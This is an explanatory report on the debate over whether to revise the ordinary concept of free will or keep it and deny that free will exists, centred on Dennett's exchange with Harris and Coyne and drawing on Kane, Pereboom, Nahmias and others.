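# Why the definition of free will matters: revising the ordinary concept, or keeping it and denying free will

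## The problem of free will and four views of the ordinary concept

Free will is the control over one's own choices and actions that, on most accounts, a person needs in order to deserve praise or blame for them. The problem of free will is whether anyone has that control if every choice has causes reaching back to before the chooser was born. Philosophers have argued about it since antiquity. The Stoics held that our actions are up to us even though causes determine all human behaviour, and Alexander of Aphrodisias, a commentator on Aristotle, attacked this view. Much of the argument concerns how choices come about and what people are able to do, but some of it concerns the term "free will" itself. If ordinary speakers use the term for a power that nobody has, philosophers can either revise the ordinary concept or keep it and conclude that there is no free will.

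The philosopher Daniel Dennett, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris and the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne largely agree about the facts but disagree about the term "free will". None of them thinks that human choices are exempt from physical causation, yet Dennett holds that normal adults have free will, while Harris and Coyne hold that nobody does. This question of definition had mostly occupied specialists, but it reached general readers through Dennett's *Reflections on "Free Will"* (2014), a long and sharp review of Harris's popular book *Free Will* (2012).

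### The basic terms

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. *Four Views on Free Will* (Fischer, Kane and colleagues, 2007) defines it as the claim that the universe has, at any time, exactly one physically possible future, and reports that most physicists and philosophers think our universe is not like that. But Ted Honderich, a philosopher who defends determinism, argues that even if particles behave by chance, ordinary cause and effect still governs choices and the electrochemistry of brains, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) summarises.

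Robert Kane, who wrote the chapter on libertarianism in *Four Views*, illustrates the threat with Jane, a law graduate choosing between a firm in Chicago and one in New York. While she deliberates, she believes both futures are open. If determinism is true, only one is open, and conditions that existed before her birth ruled out the other. It seems to Jane that she could choose either firm given exactly the same past and laws of nature. This power to choose otherwise is called libertarian (or contra-causal) free will, a term unrelated to libertarian politics.

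Incompatibilism is the view that nobody could have free will if determinism is true. The best-known argument for it is the Consequence Argument, which Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen worked out in the 1960s and 1970s. According to the argument, if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Since neither of these is up to us, our acts would not be up to us either.

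Compatibilism is the view that people could have free will even if determinism is true. Compatibilists usually reply by asking what "up to us" requires. Moritz Schlick wrote in 1930 that freedom is the opposite of compulsion, so a man is unfree when someone locks him up or points a gun at him, and most determined acts involve no such compulsion. Others, including G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer, proposed that a person could have done otherwise if she *would* have done otherwise had she chosen to. A determined act can meet this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives a counterexample in which Luke, an agoraphobic, would go outside if he chose to, but his phobia prevents him from choosing it. He meets the condition but plainly lacks the freedom to go outside. Later compatibilists add further requirements. John Martin Fischer, for example, ties moral responsibility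 to a capacity to recognise and respond to reasons, though he stays neutral on whether *free will* is compatible with determinism.

In this debate, being morally responsible for an action means being related to it in a way that makes one open to praise or blame for it. This is different from having an obligation or merely causing something. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but she may well not be to blame for it.

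The kind of responsibility that matters most here is basic desert, which means deserving blame or praise simply for what one did, whatever good or harm the blame or praise will do. This definition comes from Derk Pereboom, a philosopher who denies that anyone has such desert. Gregg Caruso and Stephen Morris isolate the idea by imagining an all-knowing judge who rewards and punishes people after death, when punishment can no longer deter, reform or protect anybody. If it would still be fair for the judge to treat two people differently because of how they had lived, it would be fair because they deserved it in this basic sense.

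Chance would reopen the futures that determinism closes, but which one Jane chose would then look like luck. Suppose that everything about her up to the moment of choice, including her character, reasons and deliberation, is consistent with either firm, and that she picks Chicago. With exactly the same history she might have picked New York, and nothing about her accounts for the difference. Sceptics about responsibility call this the luck objection, or the "disappearing agent" objection, because the agent seems to play no part in settling which choice is made. Pereboom concludes that we lack the free will needed for basic desert whether or not determinism is true. He allows that one libertarian power would suffice, in which the agent herself, and no event in her, causes the choice, but he finds no good reason to think that it exists.

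### Three questions and four answers

Shaun Nichols, a philosopher who works with psychological experiments, separates three projects in *How Can Psychology Contribute to the Free Will Debate?* (2008). The descriptive project is to find out what ordinary people think free will is, and whether their idea is consistent with determinism. The substantive project is to find out whether anything in the world fits that idea. The prescriptive project is to decide whether, if the idea is wrong, we should overhaul blame, praise and retributive punishment or leave them mostly alone. The dispute between Dennett and Harris adds the question of whether to keep the term "free will". That is a separate question, since a person could drop the term and leave the courts as they are, or keep it and reform them.

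Surveys and experiments can provide evidence about what people mean by free will, while physics, neuroscience and metaphysics bear on what exists. Neither kind of evidence settles what to do with a word whose users turn out to have been partly mistaken. Harris objects that what compatibilists defend "is not the free will that most people feel they have". This descriptive claim could be true and still leave open the prescriptive question of whether to revise the concept, because people often keep using a word after discovering that they had a false picture of the thing. Dennett doubts the claim, and adds that if it is true, people need a better concept.

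The main positions differ in how they answer the three questions.

| View | What do people mean by "free will"? | Does anything fit that meaning? | What should we do with the term? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarianism | A power to choose otherwise with the past and the laws held fixed | Yes | Keep it as it is |
| Conventional compatibilism | A power that never conflicted with determinism | Yes | Keep it as it is |
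| Revisionism | Something partly mistaken, with libertarian elements | Not all of it | Keep it and correct the meaning |
| Eliminativism | A power to choose otherwise with the past and the laws held fixed | No | Hold the meaning fixed and deny that free will exists |

Kane, Timothy O'Connor and Helen Steward are libertarians. Conventional compatibilism goes back to Thomas Hobbes and David Hume, and Kadri Vihvelin defends it today. Dennett cites a 2009 survey of philosophers in which just over 59 percent were compatibilists, 13 percent libertarians and 12 percent hard determinists, who deny free will because they think determinism is true. Those figures do not separate revisionists from other compatibilists.

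Manuel Vargas has developed revisionism most fully, and Kelly McCormick also defends it. In a review of the 2024 edition of *Four Views on Free Will*, Blomberg compares Vargas's proposal to the way people revised their idea of water. When chemists found that water was H2O and not a primitive element, people changed their idea of it but did not conclude that water doesn't exist. Fischer and colleagues sort the positions in a grid, which lists the revisionist's answer to "Do we have free will?" as "Yes (or close enough)". Dennett calls himself a compatibilist, but he also calls the popular notion of free will "a mess" and offers to improve it, so a good part of his case is revisionist.

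Harris and Coyne are eliminativists. Philosophers such as Pereboom, Caruso and Galen Strawson also deny free will, but they usually define it as the control that responsibility requires, so their denial depends less on how the public uses the phrase.

In the literature on reference, which concerns how words pick out things in the world, "preservationists" hold that free will exists and are willing to give up some of what people believe about it. McCormick (2022) uses the label this way in *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will* and contrasts it with eliminativism. This report uses the word in the same sense, so Harris and Coyne are not preservationists, because they preserve the ordinary concept of free will but deny that free will exists.

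### A broken promise

Maya borrows $500 from Tom and promises to pay him back on Friday. On Friday she has the money and remembers the promise, but after thinking it over, she spends the money on a weekend away. Nobody forced her. Suppose also that the world is deterministic, so the laws of nature and events long before her birth determined that she would spend it.

A libertarian denies that Maya broke her promise freely. On this view, she could not have paid given that past and those laws, so she does not deserve blame for failing to pay. The libertarian adds that our world is different, and that people here often could have kept the promises they break.

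A conventional compatibilist thinks Maya acted freely and that Tom may fairly resent it. She understood the promise and had the means to keep it, and she would have paid if, say, Tom had phoned to tell her he needed the money for rent. People mean something like this when they say she could have paid, and determinism does not make it false.

A revisionist agrees that Maya acted freely but disagrees about what Tom believes. When Tom thinks "she could have paid me", he may well mean that she could have done so even with everything exactly as it was, and that belief is false. Maya still had the abilities that make blame appropriate, so Tom should drop the false belief but can still call her act free.

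An eliminativist attributes the same belief to Tom and concludes that because the belief is false, nobody acts of their own free will, including Maya. On this view, Tom can still ask for his money, decline to lend to her again and tell her that she behaved badly, since all of this may affect what she does next. But he cannot truthfully claim that she deserves to suffer for what she did.

The revisionist and the eliminativist may agree on every fact in the story, including what Tom thinks. They disagree about whether he is wrong about what free will is or whether his mistake shows that free will doesn't exist. The compatibilist and the revisionist disagree about what the ordinary concept is, which interviews with enough people like Tom could in principle help settle.

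### The libertarian reply

Dennett, Harris and Coyne all reject libertarianism. *A Libertarian Response to Dennett and Harris on Free Will* (Lemos, 2017) answers the first two with a version of Kane's theory. Lemos finds compatibilism insufficient because of a case by Bruce Waller, a philosopher who would abolish moral responsibility. Ann and Barbara have each promised to help a friend move house, but would rather go to the beach. Ann deliberates briefly and goes to the beach, while Barbara deliberates longer and keeps her promise. Both are competent adults, but if determinism is true, something beyond Ann's control explains why she stopped thinking sooner, and Waller finds it unfair to blame her. He concludes that we should give up blame. Lemos agrees that blame would be unfair under determinism, but concludes that responsibility requires choices that prior causes don't determine.

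A libertarian account of free will does not need many undetermined choices. On Kane's theory, a man who sees a stranger drop her purse and hands it back without a thought may be unable, given his character, to do anything else. He still acts freely if he helped to form that character through earlier undetermined choices, which Kane calls self-forming actions. Harris's picture of a libertarian life as one driven by random impulses therefore does not fit Kane's theory.

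Harris also thinks neuroscience has shown that our choices are determined. He relies on experiments by Benjamin Libet and others, in which brain activity leading up to an action began before the subjects were aware of deciding to act. Lemos, following the philosopher Alfred Mele, replies that these subjects made trivial choices within a short time, and that the results may not apply to hard moral decisions that people ponder at length. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't give libertarians any positive evidence for their own view. Kane speculates that conflict between neural networks might produce chaos in the brain, which would magnify quantum events in single neurons until they affected a decision.

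Luck is the harder problem. Kane begins with an assassin whose arm might twitch as he fires, though nothing determines whether it will. If his arm stays steady and the victim dies, the assassin is responsible, because he succeeded in what he was trying to do. An undetermined outcome can therefore be a person's own doing. But the assassin had already made up his mind, whereas in a self-forming action the decision itself is undetermined. To extend the point to decisions, Kane describes a businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to an important meeting. He supposes that while she deliberates she is making two efforts at once, one to stop and help and one to go on. Whichever effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do.

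Dennett objects that "randomness is just randomness" wherever it occurs. Few people would think a device in a distant laboratory made the woman free if it was driven by decaying radium and sent its results into her brain by radio. Lemos agrees that the location is irrelevant, but concludes that the woman would choose freely even with the device, provided that it responded to her competing efforts as healthy neurons would. This makes it plausible that an undetermined choice can belong to the person who makes it. It does less to show that she controls which choice she makes, because her reasons and efforts could have been exactly the same up to the last moment whether she stopped to help or walked on.

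## Dennett's case for revising the concept

Unlike libertarians, Dennett thinks a person's free will lies in how well she can control what she does, and that it makes no difference whether any event in her brain is undetermined. He defended this position in *Elbow Room: The Varieties of Free Will Worth Wanting* (1984) and gave it an evolutionary basis in *Freedom Evolves* (2003), where he wrote that human freedom "is not an illusion; it is an objective phenomenon" (quoted in Reason's *Pulling Our Own Strings*). In his 2014 review of Harris, he applied the same ideas to the question of what to do with the ordinary concept.

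### Two claims about what people mean

Harris complains that compatibilists have abandoned the ordinary meaning of "free will". Dennett replies that Harris is only guessing at that meaning, and an early survey by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues found mostly compatibilist answers. Dennett also argues that if Harris has guessed right, people need a better concept.

In *The Marionette's Lament*, an open letter replying to the review, Harris (2014) complained that he could not tell whether Dennett doubts that the libertarian idea is widespread, hopes that it isn't, or doesn't much care. This is a fair description of the review, which moves quickly between the two answers. But the answers are consistent, because they cover different cases. If most people have a compatibilist concept of free will, it needs no revision, and people have what it describes. If they have a libertarian concept, Dennett proposes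 to revise it, and people have what the revised concept describes.

Dennett's case for revising the concept therefore doesn't depend on surveys. He tells Harris to criticise the improvements compatibilists propose, because an improvement can't be faulted just for differing from the original.

The case for revising the concept also requires that the new concept describe something real, and that this thing do enough of what people wanted from free will to deserve the name. The feeling of effort, for example, is real, but calling it "free will" would not correct the ordinary concept. Dennett uses analogies to show that people often correct a concept and keep the word, and an account of self-control to show that they can do so with free will.

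### Sunsets, colours and minds

Most people once believed that the sun went around the earth, and they might well have defined it as the bright thing that does so. When they learned otherwise, they didn't conclude that there was no sun. People who know that the earth turns don't call sunsets illusions either. Dennett calls sunsets "real phenomena that can mislead the naive". He says much the same about colour. People talk about colours easily when they buy paint or choose clothes, but he thinks most of them would give a badly mistaken account of what colours are. A tomato is still red even though its atoms have no colour.

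His third comparison is with the mind, which he says people ordinarily think of as separate from the body and full of miraculous features. Psychologists and neuroscientists who study memory and attention use cleaned-up versions of the ordinary concepts, and they don't deny that people remember things. This is the closest of the three comparisons to what Dennett proposes for free will, because the scientists changed the concepts deliberately and kept the words. Dennett responds to Harris's claim that compatibilism resembles theology by asking whether research on memory is theology too.

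Harris accepts what Dennett says about the sun but draws a different lesson. The sun isn't an illusion, he replies, "but geocentrism is". He has never denied that people think, make efforts and reason, and he calls these the "suns" of the mind, which any science has to keep. Free will, for him, is like the belief that the sun circles the earth, and nothing remains of it once someone explains in detail where thoughts and actions come from. (He also compares Dennett to someone who comforts believers in Atlantis by telling them that it is Sicily.)

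Harris (2012), in *Free Will and "Free Will"*, had already rejected the comparison with colour, because apples look just as red to someone who has learned the physics of light. He instead compares free will to the impression of seeing a whole scene sharply and all at once. In fact only a small central area is in focus, the eyes keep jumping from point to point, and each has a blind spot. People can notice this if they pay attention, and Harris thinks the feeling of free will also disappears when people attend closely to their own thoughts. He argues that redefining visual "continuity" to fit the facts about eyes would not be enough if the false impression caused drivers to run over pedestrians. He thinks false beliefs about freedom do comparable harm by encouraging vengeance.

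People rejected geocentrism but still believed in the sun, because "the sun" names something they could point to whatever they believed about its motion. "Geocentrism" names the belief itself, so when the belief turned out to be false, the word had nothing else to apply to. People use "free will" in both ways. In a January 2020 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll for Carroll's website, Preposterous Universe, Dennett recalled that a notary had asked whether he was signing his mortgage papers of his own free will, and he said yes. The notary's question is about a real difference between Dennett and people who are incapacitated or not in control of themselves when they sign. But a student who worries that physics leaves no room for free will has in mind a power beyond being competent and in control of oneself. If that power doesn't exist, "free will" in her sense applies to nothing real,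 as with "geocentrism".

Sunsets are a better comparison for Dennett than the sun, because the word "sunset" itself describes the false theory that the sun sets. People kept the word because they needed to talk about the event, so a term can contain a mistake and still be worth keeping. Harris could answer that the mistake in "sunset" is harmless. That would be a good reason to correct false beliefs about free will more urgently, but it would not show that there is no free will. Similarly, Harris's drivers would have to learn about their blind spots, but they would still say afterwards that they could see the road.

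Anyone who relies on either comparison has already assumed which part of the ordinary concept is essential. Dennett described this difficulty in an interview for *Free Will. Thirty Points of View* (Bonicalzi and De Caro, 2013), a special issue of the online journal *Methode*, and Coyne quotes him in *Is Dennett rethinking free will?* (2014), on the blog Why Evolution Is True. Dennett said that the everyday concept has two nearly inconsistent criteria: free will is supposed to be morally important, and a determined choice is supposed not to be free. People who care more about moral importance will find the comparison with sunsets apt, while those who think that a free choice must above all be undetermined will find geocentrism closer.

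### The ability to respond to reasons

Dennett thinks of free will as an ability that people acquire gradually, much as they learn to speak and read, so normal adults have it but infants don't. It is mainly the ability to recognise reasons, such as warnings and promises, and to act on them.

Dennett illustrates the idea with a game of bridge. A player wins a trick with her ace when she should have played her six and let the trick go. The six never occurred to her, and Harris says that nobody is free to do what doesn't occur to them. Dennett compares her with a mechanical doll that always plays its highest card in the suit. The doll would play the ace however the situation changed, but the player would have played the six if the situation had drawn her attention to the advantage of losing the trick. Her play is caused either way, but her understanding of the game is among the causes, so what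 she does varies with what she has reason to do. A player who could never see the point of losing a trick would be less free in the game.

The ability to respond to reasons is hard to find by looking at atoms or neurons. In a 2014 Salon interview, *The truth about free will*, Dennett described a pocket calculator that shows an "E" when someone divides ten by three, because the decimal never ends. A person could examine every transistor without finding out which other sums will produce an "E", but anyone who knows arithmetic can work it out. Similarly, to understand why a man pulled a trigger, we usually need to know what he believed and wanted. Dennett doesn't deny that the man's neurons caused his finger to move, but he argues that a description of the neurons alone would not show whether the man could respond to reasons.

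Dennett also distinguishes between causing an action and controlling it. Harris compares people to puppets, but Dennett objects that the past, unlike a puppeteer, is not an agent with aims. When someone sees a ripe apple and picks it, the light from the apple helps cause her action, but she controls it because she is using what she sees to get what she wants. A hidden manipulator could take that control away. Harris replied that he meant only that chance and necessity move everyone, and that he had never equated ordinary causes with a human puppeteer who overrides people's desires.

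Dennett argues that the person in control is the whole human being over time, not just a conscious witness of each moment. He wrote in *Elbow Room*, "If you make yourself really small, you can externalize virtually everything." Someone who clears her house of sweets today influences what she will eat tomorrow, even though she can't observe the brain processes that connect the two.

Dennett (2017), in *Response to De Caro, Lavazza, Lemos, and Pereboom*, listed six conditions for belonging to what he calls the Moral Agents Club. Members are well informed, have roughly well-ordered desires, are moved by reasons and are not controlled by another agent. They are also punishable, which might not be true of a robot that could restore its memory and body from backups. The sixth condition is that they "could have done otherwise". Dennett thinks that people can meet each condition to a greater or lesser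 degree, and that any precise boundary, such as a minimum driving age, is bound to be somewhat arbitrary. The sixth condition sounds like the power that determinism rules out, so his account depends on what he means by it.

### Austin's putt and the two readings of "could"

The philosopher J. L. Austin once described missing a very short putt and being annoyed because he could have holed it. He insisted that he meant he could have holed it in "conditions as they precisely were", but he also thought that "further experiments" might confirm his belief. Dennett argues that such experiments can't confirm a claim about those precise conditions. If Austin holed nine out of ten similar putts, almost anyone would accept this as showing that he could have holed the one he missed. But the conditions would differ slightly each time, since the grass might be drier or Austin more relaxed. If determinism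 is true and the conditions were exactly the same as when he missed, he would miss every time, and nobody would learn anything about his ability as a golfer. Dennett concludes that people who say "he could have done otherwise" are talking about an ability that shows itself when conditions vary.

A good golfer would hole about nine in ten putts even in a deterministic world, so a libertarian can't use the nine successes as indirect evidence that the missed putt could have gone either way.

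Dennett makes the same point with a car travelling at 60 miles an hour. It can also go at 80 or 40, but only if something changes, such as the driver pressing harder on the accelerator to reach 80. If someone could rewind time and replay the same moment, the car would do 60 again. So would a car with a weaker engine that could never reach 80, so the replay would not distinguish the car that can reach 80 from the one that can't.

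On this view, Tom can look at how Maya behaves in similar situations to find out whether she could have repaid him. If she usually pays her debts, and would have paid this one if he had reminded her or if more had been at stake, then she had the ability to pay and failed to use it. If no reminder or consequence ever made a difference to her spending, she may have lacked the ability.

Harris agrees with most of this. He accepts that general ability is what matters in assessing a golfer, and that it makes sense to urge people, unlike sharks, to do better if they are capable of it. But he points out that "could" can also refer to whether Austin could have holed that very putt with every atom in the universe where it was. In that sense Austin could not have holed it, because some condition he needed in order to succeed was missing. If the missing condition was effort, then a condition he needed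 in order to make the effort was missing too, so his failure to try was "just another missed putt".

Harris thinks this second reading is morally important. People who hate a murderer assume that he could have held back at that moment, with his brain in the state it was in. Harris argues that once they see he could not have, their hatred is irrational, even if they have good reason to lock him up. He sees a point in blame only where it influences future behavior. He acknowledges that this leads to an odd result. If Tiger Woods misses a three-foot putt, people are more inclined to say he should have made it than they would be with an average player, even though telling Woods to try harder would do less good.

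Pereboom asks a similar question about Plum, a murderer in one of his thought experiments. Even if Plum has a general ability to refrain from killing, could he have exercised it on this occasion? If the question is about what would happen with every particle in the same state, Dennett replies, "We can ask, but we shouldn't", because we would learn nothing about Plum's competence or character from the answer. He thinks it is more reasonable to ask whether something impaired or overwhelmed Plum's self-control at the time. This improves on the original account, because someone with a general ability may be unable to use it on a given day, as when a good golfer gets a cramp in the middle of a swing.

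Dennett shows that the exact-conditions reading can't distinguish competent people from incompetent ones, because in a deterministic world nobody could have done otherwise in that sense. This doesn't answer Harris, who thinks that the reading applies to everyone and that this is why nobody deserves to be hated. Dennett's better reply is that an undetermined world wouldn't give people the power they supposedly need either. If no world could provide it, he sees no reason to regret its absence or to excuse anyone for lacking it. Harris agrees that the power is impossible, but infers that any attitude that presupposes it is unjustified. They disagree about whether blaming someone fairly presupposes this power. Austin's missed putt doesn't help settle that question, because nobody thinks he deserves to suffer for missing it.

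Dennett also says that in real life people never use "could have done otherwise" to mean under exactly the same conditions. This is a claim about usage, so surveys could count against it. If they did, he could still recommend the ability reading, but he could no longer say that people had meant it all along. Coyne, in *Julian Baggini on free will* (2022) on his blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes the philosopher Julian Baggini, who uses the golfer to show that the thought that someone could have done otherwise can be useful although in one sense it is "never literally true". Dennett doesn't need a useful fiction, because on his reading the golfer's claim is true. In the interview with Carroll, he rejected the idea that free will is a "holy myth" to be preserved for the benefit of ordinary people.

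### Free will worth wanting

Dennett suggests deciding which kind of free will matters by asking which kind a person would regret not having. In the Salon interview he grants that philosophers can define many kinds that nobody could have under determinism, and asks why anyone should care. People would miss being able to make and keep promises. They would also hate to be somebody else's puppet, and to avoid this they have to notice attempts to manipulate them and keep some of their thoughts private. A buyer whose face shows an antique dealer how much she wants a table will probably pay too much for it. Being somewhat unpredictable to other people is therefore useful, but it doesn't require undetermined choices.

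Dennett accuses philosophers of a "bait-and-switch" for replacing these practical concerns with metaphysical ones. Harris accuses Dennett of the same, in almost the same words. According to Harris, people want to feel justified in seeing evildoers as the ultimate cause of their evil, and nothing on Dennett's list would justify that. Dennett can answer that this wish is not worth satisfying. But that is a judgment about what people ought to want, and it supports changing the concept more than it shows what the concept already is.

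Dennett treats responsibility the same way. Galen Strawson argues that to be ultimately responsible for what we do, we would have to cause ourselves. Dennett agrees that nobody does, but calls the requirement nonsense and says people can still be partly or even largely responsible. When Harris says he can take no credit for not having the soul of a psychopath, Dennett replies that this is half true, because Harris was lucky in his birth and upbringing but deserves partial credit for looking after the abilities they gave him. Dennett also considers Harris the author of his book, even though Harris did not create all the influences that led him to write it.

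Harris asks where this process begins. He imagines the first moment of self-control in the brain of a four-year-old. Genes and environment determine when it appears and how strong it is, and the child's later efforts to improve herself all build on it. Dennett doesn't accept that responsibility needs a definite starting point. He points out that mammals descended from reptiles, although no reptile mother differed in kind from her offspring. This is a good answer to the demand for a sharp boundary, but how much self-control the child ends up with may still be a matter of luck.

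Dennett concedes more about luck than he seems to notice. Lemos had challenged him with Waller's example of Ann, who breaks her promise, and Barbara, who keeps hers. Dennett suggests that the two women might be equally competent, and that something like a coin flip in the brain might explain the difference. In that case, he says, Ann has nothing to regret except that one of her choices went wrong "in a way beyond her control". But this is why Waller thinks it unfair to blame her. Dennett replies that no life could be free of luck, and that it is fair to make competent people take responsibility in return for the freedom society gives them. He is defending blame as part of a worthwhile arrangement, and does not claim to defend basic desert, which he calls indefensible.

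In a note to the review, Dennett compares Harris's idea of responsibility to a joke by Lee Siegel, who wrote *Net of Magic*, a book about conjuring. When Siegel tells people that he is writing a book on magic, they ask whether he means real magic. They are thinking of miracles, so he says no, he means conjuring tricks. People thus use "real magic" for the kind that doesn't exist and don't count the kind that can be performed as real. Harris says that it is wise to hold people responsible when this does some good, although they are not really responsible. Dennett objects that Harris counts responsibility as real only if it is impossible.

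The joke is a good warning against setting a standard that nothing could meet, but it also gives Harris a reply. When people ask Siegel about miracles, he honestly answers no, rather than telling them that real magic exists but is different from what they imagined. Harris thinks that people who ask about free will deserve the same answer.

### Dennett's doubts about the term

In March 2014, in *Dennett Willing to Abandon the term "Free Will"?*, Caruso (2014) pointed to another part of the *Methode* interview, where he thought Dennett acknowledged that the term "free will" might have too many anti-scientific associations to be worth keeping. Coyne took up the suggestion on his blog about two weeks later. He admitted that he had not read the whole interview, but he thought Dennett was "relenting a little". He also claimed the proposal to drop the term as his own, since he had made it at a workshop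 on naturalism that Carroll organised and Dennett attended.

Dennett's own words were more cautious. He explained that he had always assumed that free will must have something to do with responsibility. The scientists he met at the workshop thought free will was obviously incompatible with determinism. They cheerfully denied having it and thought this had no implications for morality. They advised him to abandon the term "free will" to the libertarians and ask instead whether science threatens "moral competence". Dennett himself said only that he was "beginning to appreciate the benefits of discarding the term", and immediately added that this would also take "a lot of heavy lifting" if he was to avoid misunderstanding. He gave no sign of doubting that people have the abilities he had been calling free will.

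Dennett later sometimes avoided the term "free will" but never gave it up. *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"* (Dennett, 2017) republished his review of Harris in a philosophy journal. He gave a talk the next year, and its abstract describes the term as "hopelessly entangled in controversy" and gives autonomy as the topic instead (CMU Humanists, *Carl Sagan Fest, featuring Daniel Dennett*, 2018). But *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (Dennett, 2019) again used "free will" for a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself. Coyne's *Short take on a book* (Why Evolution Is True, 2021) reports that Dennett was still defending the kind "worth wanting" in *Just Deserts* (2021), his book-length debate with Caruso.

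Dennett came closest to explaining this in his interview with Carroll. He said that if free will has to be incompatible with determinism, then it doesn't exist, but he would "prefer to say" that it "is perfectly real, it just isn't what you think it is". This is a preference between two ways of describing the same facts, and to defend it, he has to show that people are better off with a corrected concept of free will than with none.

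## Harris and Coyne's case for keeping the concept and denying free will

Harris and Coyne accept most of what Dennett says about human abilities. They agree that choices and efforts matter even though they have causes. Harris gives the example of learning Mandarin. If he takes classes and hires a tutor, he will learn to speak some, and he would not learn any without trying. But he and Coyne think "free will" means something more, which no amount of effort or skill could provide.

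In *Defining free will away* (Nahmias, 2012), Eddy Nahmias, whose early survey Dennett cites against Harris, reduces Harris's argument to two premises, that free will requires some factor X and that X is impossible. Dennett already grants that nobody has a libertarian power of choice, so he and Harris disagree mainly about whether free will requires one. Harris argues that it does by appealing to what choosing feels like, while Coyne relies more on what people say and believe.

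### The feeling of being the source

Harris holds that people ordinarily think of free will as a feeling they have from moment to moment, not as a theory of how minds work. Most people feel that they are the conscious source of their thoughts and actions. Someone who orders coffee instead of tea feels that she consciously made the choice. According to Harris, it was determined by events in her brain that she could neither observe nor influence.

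She might reply that she has always known her brain does a great deal without her noticing, and that her brain is part of her. Harris thinks this reply replaces a first-person fact with a third-person one. From her own point of view, a preference for coffee simply appeared. She can count the hidden causes as her own only when she describes herself from outside, as a scientist might. Harris accuses Dennett of making the same switch on behalf of "Average Joe", who feels free and is then told that he contains all the causes of his behaviour. In his book, Harris compares this to telling people they are made of stardust, which is true but isn't how they feel or what they had in mind when they took themselves to be free.

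On this view, a theory of free will must address whether the feeling is accurate. A theory of self-control may be true and useful without addressing the feeling, but the feeling is what made people ask about free will. Harris sees signs of it in the objection he hears most often, that there would be no point in writing books to persuade people who have no choice about what they believe. He thinks the objectors must assume that being convinced by evidence is voluntary, although he doubts they also think they decided to obey the law of gravity.

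Dennett replies that Harris "can't have it both ways". Harris himself says people are wrong to picture themselves as a conscious witness separate from their brains, so he can hardly object when Dennett corrects that picture and uses the corrected version to explain free will. Harris could answer that correcting our theory of the self doesn't change how choosing coffee feels. This is true, but it helps him only if the ordinary concept of free will is about that feeling and not about the self people take themselves to be.

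The concept must include more than the feeling, because people also attribute free will to others. Harris describes the common idea as a felt sense that "I/he/she/you could have done otherwise", but nobody feels what it is like for somebody else to choose. When Tom thinks that Maya could have paid him, he is applying a general belief about people to her. The attitudes that most worry Harris, such as hatred of criminals, are directed at others, so they depend on beliefs of this kind, which Dennett can offer to correct.

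Feeling like the source of an action is different from feeling that one could have done something else. A father who pulls his child out of the road may feel that the act was entirely his own and that he could not have done anything else. Harris treats the two ideas as one, but a compatibilist can accept the first without the second.

### What close attention reveals

Harris also claims that "the illusion of free will is itself an illusion". He means that people who pay close attention to their experience, which he says is difficult, will find no feeling of freedom in it. Thoughts and intentions appear, and nobody sees where they come from or summons them beforehand. In his view, no science is needed to refute the experience of freedom, because people never had one. This is also why he thinks people can dispel the illusion, whereas Dennett only redefines the term.

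Dennett agrees with a good part of this, and praises Harris for getting readers to look at their own decision-making and notice that it doesn't match the traditional fantasy. But he disagrees about what follows. He says people can be in control without knowing in advance what they will do. A good driver, for example, doesn't know exactly how she will respond to the next hazard, only that she will respond well. He adds that people can often trace a decision back to the thoughts that led to it. Harris answers that they still can't say why those thoughts moved them today and not yesterday, though Dennett thinks they often can.

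Introspection seems too weak to settle this. Someone can notice that a thought arrived without a visible cause, but she can't tell by introspection whether the cause was her own knowledge and values or, say, a drug. That difference matters a great deal to whether she is in control.

Harris's claim that the feeling of authorship vanishes under close attention also raises a problem for his first argument. Perhaps people never had the feeling and only believed that they did. In that case, the ordinary idea of free will is partly a mistaken theory about experience, and Harris can't fault Dennett for treating it as a theory. It seems better for Harris to say that people do have the feeling until they look closely, as with the impression of seeing a whole scene sharply. But that answer doesn't cast doubt on people's deliberating and deciding, which Dennett proposes to call free will.

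Harris also makes a claim that psychologists can test, which is that a scanner able to detect people's choices seconds before they were aware of them would challenge their status as conscious agents. Nahmias and his collaborators asked people about a similar case. Mr Jones is in a voting booth, and Dr Black, a neuroscientist and keen Democrat, is secretly reading his brain with a remote scanner. If Jones's brain activity shows that he is not going to vote for the Democrat, Black will alter it before Jones is aware of deciding. Jones votes for the Democrat, so Black never intervenes. Nearly 70 percent of participants agreed both that Jones voted of his own free will and that he was responsible for his vote, and about 20 percent disagreed. Only a minority agreed that he could have chosen not to vote for the Democrat.

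Most participants didn't think that detecting a choice early makes it unfree, and many called Jones free without agreeing that he had an alternative. But the story doesn't explain why his brain was in the state that Black detected. Someone who believes in souls could suppose that Jones's soul had caused that state, so the result counts against Harris's prediction more than against a libertarian concept of free will.

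Nahmias suspects that Harris reasons as if anything the brain does is something the person doesn't do. He replies that "causes can be caused". Someone who plans how to get twelve complicated tasks done before lunch affects what her body does that morning, even if her planning has causes of its own. Harris accepts that planning has effects but objects that she didn't create the planner. Nahmias thinks hardly anyone believes free will requires that.

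### Atlantis and Sicily

Harris asks Dennett to imagine a world in which nearly everyone believes in the lost kingdom of Atlantis. Compatibilists in this world claim that Atlantis is real because it is the island of Sicily. They argue that Sicily fits most of what people have said about Atlantis, or at least the parts that ought to matter, and they dismiss the rest as crazy. Then they urge everyone to study Sicily. But people loved the idea of Atlantis largely because they thought an advanced civilisation had disappeared under the sea, which isn't true of Sicily or anywhere else.

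The Atlantis story shows that something real can match many of the beliefs people associate with a name and still not be what they were talking about. Dennett therefore can't establish that free will exists just by listing the ways self-control resembles it. He also has to show that the features he leaves out matter less than those he keeps. Harris adds that compatibilists rarely mention how self-control differs from free will as people ordinarily understand it, even when the differences matter morally.

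Harris assumes that the libertarian power is as central to free will as the drowned civilisation is to Atlantis. Dennett would say that the central thing is the control people need to make promises and sign contracts. The Atlantis example can't settle which of them is right, because everyone already agrees about what is central to Atlantis.

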